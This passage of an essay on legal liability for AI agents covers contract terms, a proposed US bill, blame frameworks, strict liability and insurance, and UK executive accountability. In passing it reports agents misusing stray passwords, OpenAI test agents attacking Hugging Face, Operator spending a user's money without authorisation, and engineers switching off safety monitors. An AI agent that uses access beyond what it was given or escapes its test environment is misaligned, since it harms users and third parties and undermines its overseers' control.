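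The firm's contract could change that. Dickinson Wright reports that the updated commercial terms of one of the largest AI providers make business customers "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. If a court read such a term as a promise to reimburse the provider, the firm would bear the whole $1 million. The company that lost its records never agreed to the contract, so it could still claim from the provider. But a provider that can pass the cost on to the firm has less reason to fix the agent.

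Customers should arguably bear some of the cost. Only the firm knew what its agent needed to do that night, and it could have restricted the agent's access in a few minutes. But the provider trained the agent and can see how it behaves for thousands of customers, whereas the firm sees one agent and may never have had a problem before. Making the customer solely responsible by contract ignores what the provider could have done. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, covers the liability of both developers and deployers and has a separate title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

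### Liability for reckless agents

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put in place reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

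The bill would largely remove the problem of intent for developers. After the summer of 2026, no leading AI company can plausibly claim it had no reason to know what its agents could do, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. A jury would face the same kind of question as in the Tesla case, with even fewer established standards to guide it.

The test for operators is less clear. If the agent itself has to be reckless, a court would have to decide whether software can consciously disregard a risk. Hawley's own description in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* avoids that question, because he says users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the web-design firm would probably escape liability if it had followed the provider's instructions, but not if it had ignored a warning that the agent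 used stray passwords.

The bill is also limited to hacking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation. An agent can do a lot of damage without hacking anything, for example by making a bad purchase with a card its user has given it or by deleting files it has permission to edit.

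The bill's prospects are uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts bipartisan interest in AI legislation, but Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 while Donald Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further regulation, remains president. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

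### Following the human choices

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes a way to use existing law instead. His paper, described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, traces an AI's behaviour back through five layers of human choice. The last column below applies these layers to the web-design firm.

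| Layer | What people choose | What a court might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | Did the provider reward finished tasks regardless of how the agent finished them? |
| Training and alignment | Data, architecture and feedback | Did the provider train the agent not to use passwords it came across? |
| Deployment | Audience, permissions and safeguards | Why did the agent have unrestricted internet access? |
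| Instructions | What the user asks for | Did an employee tell the agent to finish at any cost? |
| Ongoing care | Monitoring and response | Had either company seen this behaviour before and done nothing? |

At each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. If the type of failure was known, nobody would be excused just because a particular output was unpredictable. At least for failures that the makers have seen before, this is the right answer to Matthias, who thought that learning machines leave nobody in control.

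Hilbert recognises that the answers may be hard to get. Several companies may have contributed to one system, later changes can alter its behaviour, and lawsuits take years. The companies often hold the evidence, so he suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, courts presume the company did not take adequate care unless it shows otherwise. He also draws on American hazardous waste law, under which one polluter may have to pay the whole cleanup bill if the harm can't be divided. The company that lost its records could then collect from whichever defendant had money, and leave the defendants to argue over their shares.

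His framework is more useful for dividing responsibility after a harm than for getting anyone to prevent it. He says that everyone in the "village" that raises an AI bears a duty of care. But Darley and Latané found that people who share a duty are often slower to act on it, and the web-design firm can't tell from a list of five layers which employee should have checked the agent's permissions that evening.

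### Dogs, wolves and strict liability

Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain start from ownership. They use categories inspired by medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives wrong advice | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified |
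| High risk | Pit bull: an AI that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents by themselves |

Owners answer for the agents they own. For agents without owners, the group wants rules that keep them away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner, permissions and authority. A bill in the House of Representatives with a similar aim would have the government's standards agency develop standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them, although most organisations could ignore the standards (Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

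Dog tags for agents might have let Hugging Face learn within hours whose agents had attacked it, but they would do less to stop an agent that removes its tag. Harvard Magazine presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own tests, so they were closer to a pit bull that had escaped from its yard. If losing control of an agent were enough to make it a wolf, a company could escape liability when it most deserves to be held liable.

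For agents that can't be traced to anyone, Weinstock suggests making the agent itself liable, as the law does with corporations. A corporation can pay damages from its own assets, but an agent usually has none, so victims would depend on the insurance pools or compensation funds he also proposes.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, rejects legal personhood for AI. It wants a law that makes frontier developers, the few companies that build the most advanced models, strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and developers could never defend themselves by saying the model acted on its own. This would close the gap that Hawthorne identifies, since a careful developer would still have to pay. But the law would exempt deployers and cover only catastrophes, so it would not help the company that lost $1 million of records, and perhaps not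 Hugging Face.

Strict liability does little for victims if the developer can't pay damages. The panel Keith describes discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear plants to carry insurance and to contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. The panellists warned that AI risk is hard to price, partly because different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

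Shared weaknesses make losses harder to insure. Suppose ten companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected total is $100 million a year whether or not the risks are related. If they are independent, the chance of two or more losses in the same year is about 0.4 percent, so an insurer with $1 billion in reserve can almost always pay. If all ten companies' systems share one flaw and fail together, there is a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion loss. The insurer then needs ten times the reserve, so it will charge more or refuse to sell the policy.

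### One executive with her name on it

Another way to stop people from blaming each other is to name one responsible person in advance. The UK has done this in banking since 2016 under the Senior Managers Regime. Each senior manager has a document that sets out what she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can penalise her personally if they prove that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The original law required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament changed this in May 2016, two months after the regime began.

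The case closest to software agents involves TSB, a bank that moved its customers' data to a new computer system in 2018. The system failed, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure the bank supervised the supplier that ran the system, or to check that the supplier was ready.

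Abarca hadn't written the software, and nobody expected him to watch it run. The regulator penalised him for poor supervision. Supervising was his job, and he had months to get it right. Under a similar rule for agents, a regulator would check whether an executive had limited the agents' permissions, tested the alarms and read the reports of earlier incidents. An ordinary person can do these things but can't read 70,000 messages.

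He was hardly a scapegoat for the bank, which paid about 600 times as much. But the ratio understates what he lost, because shareholders bear a company's fine and a personal fine can also damage a career. One case can't show whether the threat of penalties makes other managers more careful. Regulators have rarely fined senior managers for failures of supervision, which could mean that the regime works or that such failures are hard to prove.

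Whether a named executive becomes a moral crumple zone depends mostly on her powers. It is fair to ask why she didn't stop a training run, refuse a deployment or demand staff for monitoring if she had the power to do so, but if she can only advise, the company has chosen in advance whom to blame. The British design reduces this risk by penalising managers only for unreasonable conduct and by leaving the company liable as well. An AI law that copied the named-executive requirement without these two safeguards would be much worse.

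American proposals target people at different levels of a company. Murphy says the Hawley-Murphy bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. An engineer who secretly switches off a monitor may deserve such a penalty. But an engineer might also switch it off because her manager wants a training run finished by Friday, and prosecutors will find her name in the logs more easily than his. If the company has already named the executive responsible for that monitor, it will be harder to hold only the engineer accountable.
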